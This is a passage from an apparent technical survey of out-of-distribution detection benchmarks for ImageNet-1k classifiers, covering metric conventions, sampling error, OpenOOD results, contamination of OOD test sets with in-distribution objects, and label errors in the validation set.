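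A method tuned or trained on OOD images keeps some of its advantage even when those images and the test images come from different classes. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier with extra OOD images. Zhang and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and took the extra images from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appear in the test sets. Its near-OOD AUROC was 88.30%, compared with 80.27% for MSP on an ordinary network. On the far-OOD sets the gain was less than half as large (81.41% against 77.76%). They attribute the near-OOD result to the extra images resembling one of the near-OOD test sets, which also comes from ImageNet.

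### Copied baselines

Copying results from earlier papers saves the time needed to rerun every competing method, but the comparison is fair only if the new experiment repeats the old conditions. On the four MOS test sets, Energy had an average FPR95 of 71.03% with BiT-S and 58.41% with a ResNet-50. A new rule that reached 60% on a ResNet-50 would seem to beat Energy by 11 points if compared with the copied BiT-S result, but it would be worse than Energy on the same ResNet-50.

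The KL Matching discrepancy shows that even a copied result for the right backbone can mislead. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression* reports an FPR95 of 27.2% on iNaturalist for its method, C-PEPR, which is 18.4 points better than KL Matching in the same paper's test. With Huang and Li's figure of 27.36% for KL Matching, the gap would have been only about 0.2 points.

Huang and Li measured an average AUROC of 90.11% for MOS and 79.29% for MSP. Zhang and colleagues, using a ResNet-50 and their far-OOD sets, measured 82.75% for MOS and 85.23% for MSP. Their MOS network was also less accurate than the ordinary one (72.81% against 76.18%), whereas Huang and Li found almost no loss of accuracy. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the network, its training and some of the OOD images all differ. But copying 90.11% into a table of ResNet-50 results would make MOS appear to beat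 MSP by almost five points, even though it scored lower than MSP with that network.

Careful researchers therefore rerun their baselines. They can still report the earlier results in a separate column, where a large discrepancy would indicate that some condition has changed.

### Which images count as positive

FPR95 has two meanings, depending on whether ID or OOD images are positive. With ID images as positive, as in the results above, the threshold $\gamma$ accepts 95% of ID images. With OOD images as positive, one sets a different threshold $\gamma'$ that flags 95% of OOD images, and counts the ID images that it also flags:

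$$\text{ID positive: } P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) \ge \gamma\big), \qquad \text{OOD positive: } P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) < \gamma'\big)$$

FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether the threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images or to flag 95% of the OOD images. Suppose 90 of 100 ID images score 1, the other ten are blurry and score 0, and all OOD images score 0.5. To accept 95 ID images, the threshold has to drop to 0, which lets every OOD image pass, so FPR95 is 100%. To flag 95% of the OOD images, the threshold has to be just above 0.5, which also flags the ten blurry ID images, so FPR95 is 10%.

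AUROC is 90% in both cases because swapping the labels and negating the scores does not change which ID–OOD pairs are ranked correctly.

AUPR does change, because its chance level is the share of positive images. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression* reports an AUPR of 90.9% and an AUROC of 56.0% for C-PEPR on Textures. With 50,000 ID images and 5,640 Textures images, guessing would score an AUPR of about 90% if the ID images were positive and about 10% if the OOD images were.

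The two versions of OpenOOD describe opposite conventions for the positive class. Yang and colleagues use ID images, while Zhang and colleagues use OOD images, citing general machine-learning practice and Hendrycks and Gimpel. Zhang and colleagues also reverse the score, so that a higher value means an image is more likely to be OOD. AUROC has the same meaning in both versions, but FPR95 and AUPR values should not be compared between them without knowing how the software computed them.

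Software may not follow its stated convention. Running it on the invented scores above shows which class it treats as positive. An FPR95 of 100% means ID, and 10% means OOD. For AUPR, some software avoids the ambiguity by reporting both versions. pytorch-ood, another library for testing detectors, lists them as "AUPR IN" and "AUPR OUT" in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*.

### Sampling error and training runs

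Part of any difference between detectors is chance, because a test set is only a sample of the images it could have contained. With ID as positive, FPR95 is a simple proportion, the share of $n$ OOD images that pass a threshold. If the true share is $p$ and the threshold is fixed, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Rozumnyi and colleagues use this bound for their own test set. With 655 images, the standard error is at most 1.95 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends at most about 3.9 points either way. With 10,000 images, as in iNaturalist, SUN and Places, the standard error is at most 0.5 points.

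They also checked the effect of test set size by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger test sets. The average FPR95 over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the full result, and the standard deviation across subsets was 1.39 to 1.80 points. A small test set therefore makes FPR95 noisier but does not bias it.

The bound treats the threshold as fixed, although it is estimated from a sample of ID images. With 45,000 ID images, this adds little uncertainty, because the share of ID images that pass has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

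The bound also assumes that the OOD images are independent draws. The 10,000 iNaturalist images come from 110 plant classes, and a detector that accepts one photograph of a species will often accept another. If the detector gave the same result for every photograph of a species, the set would be no more informative about unknown plants in general than 110 images, and the standard error could reach 4.8 points.

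When two detectors run on the same images, the uncertainty in the difference between their FPR95 values depends on how many images they disagree on. If detector A wrongly accepts $b$ images that B rejects, and B wrongly accepts $c$ images that A rejects, the difference in FPR95 over $n$ out-of-distribution images is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. On the classifier DINOv3-7B, for example, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best rule led the second-best by 2.8 points, which is about 18 of the 655 images. If the rules disagreed on 100 images, the lead would be 1.8 standard errors and could easily be chance. If they disagreed on 40, it would be 2.8 standard errors and fairly convincing. Readers can't tell which case applies from two published FPR95 values, so it helps when authors also release the score of every image.

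Retraining the network changes the results, and using more test images does not remove that variation. Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times for every ID set except ImageNet-1k. On ImageNet-200, the near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.06 points for MSP and 0.98 for ReAct. On ImageNet-1k, where each rule has only one result, ASH leads ReAct by 0.79 points. If ReAct varies as much there as on ImageNet-200, retraining the ResNet-50 could put ReAct ahead.

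Variation between runs can also be larger on single test sets than on the average. In the ten runs of *Predicted Embedding Power Regression*, the standard deviation of C-PEPR's AUROC was 0.9 points for the average over all 14 OOD sets but 4.7 points for amphibians. All ten runs used the same frozen backbone, so they show only the variation from training the added layers.

### OpenOOD's shared protocol

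OpenOOD is an attempt to hold all these conditions constant. Yang and colleagues wrote the first version because some papers reported results only on the datasets where their method did well, and because some older benchmarks had become too easy, with scores above 99%. They put 35 methods into one software package that runs them on the same data. ImageNet-1k was one of the first version's ID sets, but Zhang and colleagues note that most of its experiments used small datasets.

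In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues identify three problems in the literature. Researchers study nearly the same task under two names, OOD detection and open-set recognition, and seldom compare methods across the two. Datasets also differ from paper to paper, and some researchers train or tune their methods on the OOD test images. The first version of OpenOOD had a related fault, since some classes appeared in both its OOD training images and its OOD test images. Methods trained on the OOD training images could therefore learn to recognise some of the "unknown" classes directly.

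Version 1.5 therefore assigns each image a single role.

| Role | Images for the ImageNet-1k benchmark |
|---|---|
| ID training | the unchanged ImageNet-1k training set |
| ID tuning | 5,000 validation images |
| ID test | the other 45,000 validation images |
| OOD tuning | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O |
| Near-OOD test | SSB-hard (49,000 images) and NINCO (5,879 images) |
| Far-OOD test | iNaturalist, Textures and the rest of OpenImage-O |

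For each post-hoc rule, the software tries several settings and uses the one with the highest AUROC on the tuning images for the test. The near-OOD result is the unweighted average of the AUROCs on SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD result is the average over the other three sets.

The tuning images are separate from the test images, but they come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD sets, so a rule with many settings can adapt to that kind of photograph. None come from SSB-hard or NINCO. Tuning may therefore favour adjustable rules on far-OOD images, while a rule without settings, such as MSP, gains nothing. However, all rules get the same tuning images, which is a clear improvement on papers in which each method had its own.

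OpenOOD also has a public leaderboard, which its front page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describes as covering more than 35 methods and their combinations. The page includes a short example program that loads a specific set of published ResNet-50 weights and takes the image preparation from the same file, so everyone who runs it tests the same network on identically prepared images. Zhang and colleagues intended the leaderboard to grow through outside submissions. A submission may use a different network, and its rank then reflects both the network and the detection rule.

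### The ImageNet-1k results

The table below gives Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1k results for 19 post-hoc rules. All use the same ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.18%, so differences in the results come from the rules and their tuning.

Several of the rules are new here:

- TempScale is MSP with the logits first divided by a temperature.
- OpenMax replaces the softmax with a version that estimates the probability of an unknown class.
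- SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.
- DICE removes some weights from the last layer before computing the logits.
- Gram looks for unusual correlations among features in the intermediate layers.
- RankFeat modifies the feature matrix before the network computes its logits.
- The Mahalanobis ensemble combines distances from several layers.

| Scoring rule | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near rank | Far rank |
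|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 1 | 1 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 2 | 2 |
| TempScale | 77.14 | 87.56 | 3 | 13 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99 | 86.38 | 4 | 14 |
| KL Matching | 76.64 | 87.60 | 5 | 12 |
| MaxLogit | 76.46 | 89.57 | 6 | 8 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 7 | 15 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 8 | 9 |
| OpenMax | 74.77 | 89.26 | 9 | 11 |
| ODIN | 74.75 | 89.47 | 10 | 9 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 90.92 | 11 | 5 |
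| DICE | 73.07 | 90.95 | 12 | 4 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 90.25 | 13 | 6 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | 14 | 3 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 | 15 | 7 |
| Gram | 61.70 | 79.71 | 16 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.25 | 17 | 17 |
| RankFeat | 50.99 | 53.93 | 18 | 19 |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 49.67 | 67.52 | 19 | 18 |

Among the post-hoc rules, near-OOD and far-OOD results rise together mainly because the same two rules are at the top and the same four at the bottom. For the 13 rules in between, the near-OOD ranking is nearly the reverse of the far-OOD ranking, with a rank correlation of about −0.8, so anyone choosing among them has to decide which kind of unknown image matters more.

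Progress over MSP, the 2016 baseline, is also uneven. On far-OOD images, ASH beats MSP by 10.5 points, and 14 of the 18 other rules beat MSP too. On near-OOD images, ASH's lead is about 2 points, and only six rules beat MSP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images.

Comparing methods that change the training needs more caution, because each comes with its own network. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, scored 76.52% on near-OOD images and 90.00% on far-OOD images. CIDER, which trains the features to form tight, well-separated classes, scored 68.97% and 92.18%. Zhang and colleagues used published weights where they could and otherwise trained an existing ResNet-50 for another 30 epochs, so a weak result may reflect that shorter training as well as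 the method. None of the training methods in their table matched ASH, but better training and a better scoring rule can add to each other. The best near-OOD result in the study, 82.16%, combines ASH with the AugMix network.

Zhang and colleagues mainly conclude that no single method wins everywhere. ASH leads the post-hoc rules on both kinds of ImageNet-1k test, but KNN leads on near-OOD for CIFAR-10 and TempScale leads on near-OOD for ImageNet-200. They attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. That inconsistency cannot explain why the rankings change within their own results, since they ran every method under one protocol. It may have contributed indirectly, if researchers developed each method for a particular set of benchmarks.

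The AUROC table also omits running time, and of two detectors with equal AUROC, one may be too slow for the application. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 images and found that MSP, MaxLogit and ReAct added little to the time needed to classify an image, while others, including ASH and KNN, could take many times as long.

### Defining near and far by performance

The first version of OpenOOD classed a dataset as near-OOD if it differed from the ID images only in its classes, and as far-OOD if it also differed visibly in style. For ImageNet-1k, Textures, handwritten digits and house numbers were far-OOD, while iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were near-OOD. Near-OOD images therefore did not have to resemble the ID classes, although the name might suggest that they did.

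Version 1.5 moved both of those test sets to the far-OOD group. Zhang and colleagues argue that with 1,000 varied classes, it is hard to say which unknown classes are close in meaning, so they grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well detectors did on them. The near-OOD averages in the first version and version 1.5 therefore cover different test sets, even though they have the same name.

This definition is circular if near-OOD means "hard for current detectors", because the finding that near-OOD detection remains harder then follows from the grouping. The labels could also go out of date as networks improve. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 rules on EVA02-L, a newer classifier pretrained on more than ImageNet-1k. For the best rule on each set, FPR95 was 33.1% on SSB-hard, 21.2% on Textures, 16.9% on NINCO, 5.8% on OpenImage-O and 1.2% on iNaturalist. Textures, a far-OOD set, was therefore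 harder than NINCO, a near-OOD set.

Part of that reversal may come from the test images. Rozumnyi and colleagues used all 5,640 Textures images, including the honeycombs, which a detector should accept as in-distribution. The reversal is therefore evidence against a fixed order of difficulty, but it isn't conclusive.

The grouping also has some support that doesn't depend on detectors. The SSB-hard classes are close to the ImageNet-1k classes in WordNet, so the set would count as near-OOD by meaning too. The circularity does not make comparisons between rules unfair, because every rule is tested on the same images whatever the groups are called. It matters when someone reads a near-OOD average as a measure of how well a detector handles unknown classes that resemble known ones. Separate results for SSB-hard and NINCO are more informative for that purpose than their average.

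## Are the out-of-distribution test images really outside ImageNet-1k's classes?

Many of the out-of-distribution test images contain objects from ImageNet-1k's classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet-1k and searched them for objects from the 1,000 classes. They excluded images they could not decide on. In three of the sets, more than half of the remaining images showed an object from one of the classes.

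| Test set | Images with an ID object | Where the images come from |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 50 scene categories chosen by Huang and Li |
| Species | 57.0% | wildlife photographs from iNaturalist |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | ImageNet-21k classes far in meaning from ImageNet-1k |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | ImageNet-21k classes close in meaning to ImageNet-1k |
| COOD | 38.2% | ImageNet-21k classes filtered by Galil and colleagues |
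| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 1,000 random ImageNet-21k classes |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% | classes in the 2010 ImageNet challenge but not the 2012 one |
| Textures | 25.6% | photographs of 47 kinds of pattern |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | ImageNet-21k images that fooled a ResNet-50 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Flickr photographs checked one by one |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 110 plant classes chosen by Huang and Li |

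With 400 images per set, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for Places and 1.5 for iNaturalist, so chance cannot explain the gap between them. Dropping the four Textures categories whose names overlap with ImageNet classes, as the ViM study did, lowers the Textures rate only to 20.0%. The survey does not include SUN, the remaining MOS test set.

### Overlapping categories and stray objects

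Some of the overlap is categorical, where the source category is an ImageNet-1k class under another name or a narrower version of one. Huang and Li picked Places categories that seemed to be missing from ImageNet-1k, but a "hayfield" contains the ImageNet-1k class "hay" and a "cornfield" contains "corn". Most "underwater" pictures show a coral reef or a scuba diver, both ImageNet-1k classes.

The largest of the ten groups in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with ImageNet-1k's "mushroom" class. This affects how to interpret the earlier results for C-PEPR, which got its highest AUROC across its 14 test sets, 96.7%, on fungi. To score that well, it had to rate most mushrooms as less in-distribution than the ordinary ID images.

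Overlap also occurs when an image from an OOD category happens to contain an ID object. An image from the category "sky" may include an aeroplane, a table knife may lie beside a plate, and the stripes in a "striped" texture may belong to a zebra.

Filtering categories by name can't catch ImageNet-1k objects that happen to appear in an image, and it also misses some overlap between the categories themselves. In WordNet, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, but most of its images show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1k class. An automatic filter would have to recognise in-distribution objects in difficult pictures, which is close to the task the benchmark is meant to test. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a test set can't be both clean and challenging unless people check the images.

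### What contamination does to the scores

Suppose a share $p$ of a test set actually shows ID objects. If a detector accepts these images at rate $a$ and the truly OOD images at rate $f$, the benchmark reports

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

although $f$ is the figure one wants. Take $p = 0.5$. Detector A accepts 20% of the truly OOD images and 90% of the images with ID objects, so it measures 55%. Detector B accepts 30% and 50%, so it measures 40%. B looks 15 points better, even though it lets through more unknown images and rejects more known ones.

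More generally, if A has the lower true rate, it will still measure worse than B whenever

$$a_A - a_B > \frac{1-p}{p}\,(f_B - f_A)$$

On Places the fraction is about 0.7, so a true lead of 10 points disappears if A's acceptance rate on images with ID objects is about 7 points higher. On iNaturalist the fraction is 39, so no difference in $a$ could make a 10-point lead disappear.

The formula also gives a minimum FPR95 for a detector that accepts 95% of the images with ID objects, as it does elsewhere. On Places, that minimum is about 56.5%, which the detector would reach if it rejected every OOD image. Huang and Li measured 49.54% for MOS on Places, so MOS must have rejected a fair number of images that it should have accepted.

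A better classifier can do worse at out-of-distribution detection, as one photograph in Bitterwolf and colleagues shows. The photograph is of a flying fox, a large bat that is not in ImageNet-1k, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough for MSP to accept the image as in-distribution. A ResNet-50 misclassified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that MSP rejected the image. Because the benchmark labels the image out-of-distribution, it counts only the transformer's result as an error.

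Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the FPR95 of MSP and Mahalanobis on a vision transformer before and after removing the images with ID objects. FPR95 fell by 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for Mahalanobis on Species, and by 19.6% and 26.3% on Places. These figures are probably percentage points. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were images with ID objects, and removing them would cut its FPR95 by at least 65% in relative terms.

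Cleaning the test set lowers FPR95 by $p(a-f)$, where $p$ is the fraction of test images that contain ID objects, $a$ is the fraction of those images that the detector accepts as ID, and $f$ is the fraction of truly OOD images that it accepts. If the gains are in percentage points, Mahalanobis's acceptance rate on Species was about 58 points higher for images with ID objects than for truly OOD ones, while MSP's was about 45 points higher. The contaminated test therefore understated Mahalanobis's advantage.

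Rozumnyi and colleagues made a similar comparison with EVA02-L, a more accurate classifier. For each test set, they report the lowest FPR95 among 21 scoring rules, both on the full set and on the images kept after the 2023 inspection.

| Test set | FPR95, full set | FPR95, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Species | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| SSB-easy | 30.0 | 7.3 |
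| Places | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Textures | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| COOD | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 22.6 | 12.2 |

Removing the contaminated images cuts the average error rate by nearly half and changes the order of difficulty. SSB-easy had looked much harder than ImageNet-O, a set chosen to mislead classifiers, but is easier than ImageNet-O after cleaning. Textures had looked harder than NINCO, on which the best rule has an FPR95 of 16.9%, but is also easier than NINCO after cleaning. Contamination was therefore most of the reason a far-OOD set seemed harder than a near-OOD one.

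The best rule also changed on seven of the 11 sets. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, because each clean sample contains only 151 to 383 images and the best rule is chosen from 21 candidates.

On Textures, the same rule ranked first both times, so one can solve the formula for $a$, which is roughly 55%. This is far below the 95% acceptance rate for validation images. Many of the ID objects are small, partly hidden or in the background, and even a strong detector often misses them. Contamination therefore inflates FPR95 less than the floor calculation would suggest. But a future detector that found more of these objects would have a higher, and therefore worse, FPR95.

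AUROC has a similar problem. If the images with ID objects scored like ordinary ID images, a detector would correctly rank only half of the pairs that include them, and an otherwise perfect detector would have an AUROC of $1 - p/2$, or about 79% on SSB-hard. The actual maximum is higher because these images tend to score lower than validation images, and EVA02-L reached 92.7%. But SSB-hard makes up half of the near-OOD average in OpenOOD v1.5, so that average partly measures how readily a detector rejects images with ID objects.

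### NINCO

As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a hand-checked set of 5,879 images. Before inspecting the images, they decided whether each candidate class was outside ImageNet-1k.

They applied a strict rule to the class names. Each ImageNet-1k class has several synonyms, and a picture counts as OOD only if it fits none of them. For example, one class has the names "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The second name refers only to the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan can't be used because it fits the first. The northern elephant seal is allowed because, among other differences, it lacks the external ears of the class "sea lion".

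They excluded an image if any part of an ID object was visible, or if they could not tell. They also removed pictures that didn't show the OOD object, such as photos of animal tracks, which are common on iNaturalist. Of the 64 classes, 35 are cleaned versions of classes from Species. The others include four kinds of object from a nursing-home collection and three scene categories from Places.

Of eleven detection methods tested on a wide range of classifiers, few reliably improved on MSP. Only relative Mahalanobis and methods based on the angle between feature vectors did so fairly consistently. Ordinary Mahalanobis was the best method on a pretrained vision transformer but often did worse on other networks. For all but one classifier, the best method used the network's features directly instead of only its logits.

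With MSP, mean FPR95 fell roughly in line with the classifier's error rate on ID images. This relation disappeared when each classifier used its best detection method, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well a network can detect unknown images with a better method than MSP. The cleaned samples of the eleven older test sets led to similar overall conclusions about methods and models, which suggests that the findings don't depend on NINCO's particular classes.

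Some of the classes that the best detector missed are hard for people too. It accepted 91% of the images of the cat-faced spider, a species that networks confuse with the barn spider. Other classes should be easier, but it still accepted 73% of the images of chicken quesadillas, which networks tend to label as burritos, and 69% of those of spaghetti bolognese, which they tend to label as carbonara.

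NINCO excludes by design photographs that show an unknown object next to a known one, though these are common in real use. Its classes are weighted towards living things because so much of it comes from Species. Rozumnyi and colleagues add that the images come from outside ImageNet's collection process, so a detector might exploit differences in style. The inspection could also have missed known objects, because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind and a classifier suggested only five beside each picture.

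### Papers from 2025 still describe the older sets as clean

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) say that all 5,640 Textures images are disjoint from the ImageNet-1k categories and that Huang and Li's versions of Places and SUN have no semantic overlap with them. Rakotoarivony likewise says that a group of out-of-distribution sets, including Places, Textures and SSB-hard, shares no classes with the in-distribution set. Both papers also include tests on NINCO.

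ID objects in the test images can make a lower FPR95 hard to interpret. Meza De la Jara and colleagues propose using several layers of a vision-language model instead of only the last one, which lowered FPR95 on Places from 43.67% to 35.71%. If 59.5% of the Places images show ID objects, the new method accepts at most 60% of those as ID. From the Places result alone, we can't tell whether the method improved by rejecting more unknown scenes or more images of ID classes such as hay and seashores. The NINCO result is much better evidence for the method, because FPR95 fell from 79.69% to 66.74% on images that people had checked for ID objects.

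Authors who need the older sets to compare results with earlier papers could reduce the problem by also reporting results on the 2,715 clean images from the eleven sets, which Bitterwolf and colleagues released for this purpose.

### Wrong labels among the ID images

Some in-distribution images are mislabeled too, partly because of how ImageNet's makers collected the labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that they showed workers an image with one proposed label and asked whether the label was right. Someone who sees a wild cat and the word "lynx" may agree without considering which other cats it could be. For 10,000 of the validation images, the study instead had annotators choose from a short list of candidate labels.

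Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new human labels for the ImageNet validation set. Recent classifiers had improved substantially less on these labels than on the original ones. The original labels were also no longer the best predictor of the new ones. Part of the apparent progress may have come from classifiers learning patterns specific to the original labelling process.

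Estimates of the error rate vary with the method. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated it at about 6% for the validation set in 2021. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* describes the 2021 method as combining a statistical technique for finding suspicious labels with checks by five paid workers. The workers would not have seen labelling errors that the technique missed.

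The most thorough relabelling is ReImageNet, from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation images. They worked on groups of related classes, so nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind, and wrote a definition for each class before labelling its pictures. They could see suggestions from an object detector and a vision-language model. They drew a box around each ID object that stood out, instead of choosing one label per image.

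About 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 33.3% of the images, there were objects from more than one ImageNet-1k class, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier relabelling efforts. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to initially asking annotators to label every visible object.

Of the 12%, 4,150 images (8.3% of the total) have the wrong label but show another ImageNet-1k class, so they are still ID and a detector should accept them. The other 1,886 (3.8%) show no ImageNet-1k object and are really OOD.

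These images affect FPR95 through the threshold. Suppose a share $q$ of the supposedly ID images is really OOD, and the detector accepts these at rate $r$. When it accepts 95% of the whole collection, the share of true ID images it accepts is

$$t = \frac{0.95 - q\,r}{1-q}$$

If $q$ is 1.3%, the share that Rozumnyi and colleagues later confirmed, and $r$ is 65%, then $t$ is 95.4%. Even if the detector rejected all of these images, $t$ would be only 96.3%. The threshold is therefore slightly too lenient, which makes FPR95 slightly too high. This effect is small compared with that of contamination in the OOD sets, where cleaning changed some results by more than 20 points.

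### Fi-ImageNet-1k: mislabelled images as a test set

Rozumnyi and colleagues turned these labelling errors into an OOD test. They began with 2,597 validation images that ReImageNet had not assigned to any class. The ReImageNet annotators had marked 474 as showing no ImageNet-1k class and 2,123 as uncertain. The total is higher than the 1,886 above, perhaps because the relabelling was still being revised.

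Two new annotators judged each image independently. They had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of ImageNet-1k classes that the picture might show. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image got a verdict only if all three reached agreement. To count as OOD, an image had to show an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes and contain no ID object.

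| ReImageNet's mark | OOD | ID | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1k class | 205 | 197 | 72 | 474 |
| Uncertain | 450 | 765 | 908 | 2,123 |
| All | 655 | 962 | 980 | 2,597 |

The first row covers 474 images that trained annotators had declared to be outside ImageNet-1k. A more careful check found an ID object in 197 of them, almost as many as it confirmed as OOD. Any test set that relies on a single round of human checking may have such errors.

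The 655 confirmed images show 522 different things. In 358 of the images, the object is closely related to what the original label names, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx", a tayra labelled "weasel" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". The rest are more loosely related to their labels, such as a sky full of clouds labelled "wool".

Detectors do very badly on these images. Among eight supervised classifiers, each tested with 21 post-hoc rules, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B with normalised relative Mahalanobis. A ResNet-50 with its best rule had an FPR95 of 80.2%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 22 more classifiers, and none had an FPR95 below 64.4%.

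With EVA02-L and the best of the 21 rules for each test set, FPR95 ranges from 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants to 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The classifier, the ID images and the pool of rules are the same throughout, so current detectors can appear to miss about one unknown image in 80 or about two in three, depending on the OOD images. Among the other sets that people had checked throughout, FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from ImageNet-21k.

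ImageNet-1K-OOD, the hardest of the older sets, is 16.8 points easier than Fi-ImageNet-1k on FPR95 but about equally hard on AUROC (83.3% against 84.2%). The AUROCs are similar because ImageNet-1K-OOD is contaminated. On its clean sample, the AUROC is 91.3%.

The sampling error for 655 images is too small to explain gaps this large. But there is little more than one image per concept, which is too few to tell which kinds of object are hardest for a detector.

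People had accepted each image into ImageNet as an example of its original label, so the set consists of things that people mistook for an ImageNet-1k class. It therefore measures performance on hard cases, not on unknown objects in general. The same is true of ImageNet-O, except that its images were selected using a ResNet-50's mistakes instead of people's.

Another advantage is that the ID and OOD images come from the same source, so a detector gets little help from differences in style. The same was true when Roady and colleagues split ImageNet-1k in half.

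The training images may contain the same labelling errors, though the experiments do not test this. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* points out that ImageNet's makers used the same procedure for those images. If they also include black-footed cats labelled "lynx", the classifiers learned to treat such cats as lynxes. A detector that accepts one is then repeating a mistake in its training data, and a better scoring rule might not fix it. ReImageNet covers only the validation set, so it can't show how common these errors are in the training set.

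### Disagreement about what counts as OOD

The contamination rates depend on a definition that not every user would choose. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as ID if an ID object is visible anywhere in it. By that standard, the photo of a flying fox in front of oranges is ID, and accepting it was correct, even though the transformer had not recognised the bat. Someone using the classifier to identify wildlife would want to know that the main subject was unfamiliar, so for that purpose the ResNet's rejection was the better outcome.

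Annotators also have to decide how small an object can be and still count. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but found that the labels then depended on how hard each person looked. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings. They changed the rule to include only objects that stand out on first viewing. A picture with a tiny car in the distance may therefore count as contaminated by an ID object under the stricter rule but not under ReImageNet's.

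Class boundaries are also uncertain. Volkov and colleagues rewrote some class names and definitions because the original names often did not match the pictures. If most images in a class show something other than what its name says, one can call them OOD based on the name or ID based on the pictures. Calling them ID is a fairer test of a classifier, which learns from the pictures, but calling them OOD is closer to what a user who sees only the label would expect. Volkov and colleagues also count a toy or a drawing, marked separately, as an example of the thing it depicts. A toy gun is therefore ID under their rules, although a security system might need to treat it as OOD.

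Even with good evidence, careful people could not settle the labels of 980 ambiguous images. Rozumnyi and colleagues left these images out, which avoids scoring a detector against doubtful labels, but a deployed detector would still have to accept or reject each one. Between 1.3% and 3.3% of the ImageNet-1k validation images are OOD, depending on how the ambiguous ones are counted.

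## What changes when the model was pretrained on more than ImageNet-1k?

A network trained only on ImageNet-1k predicts the same 1,000 classes that label its training data. Many current classifiers are pretrained on a larger collection, such as ImageNet-21k or images from the web, before being trained on the 1,000 classes. Their pretraining data may include many photographs of donuts or fur seals, which the benchmark treats as unknown. These classifiers still predict only the ImageNet-1k classes, but those classes no longer describe all their training data.

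An image is still OOD if it shows no object from the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, but a network pretrained on more data may have already learned about the object it shows. The detector then has to flag a familiar object because it is outside those classes, whereas with a network trained only on ImageNet-1k, it has to flag an object the network never learned about.

According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues raised this problem for a smaller benchmark. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k are good at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, perhaps partly because many CIFAR-100 classes are also in ImageNet-21k. On ImageNet-1k, the overlap can extend to the test images themselves. The images in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k may have trained on them, with their labels.

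### Three relations between the model and ImageNet-1k

| Model | Data before ImageNet-1k | Use of ImageNet-1k's training images | What the 1,000 classes describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet-1k alone | none | all of the training | training data and answers |
| Pretrained, then adapted | a larger collection, with or without labels | the last stage of training | last training stage and answers |
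| Zero-shot | usually images with captions from the web | none | answers only |

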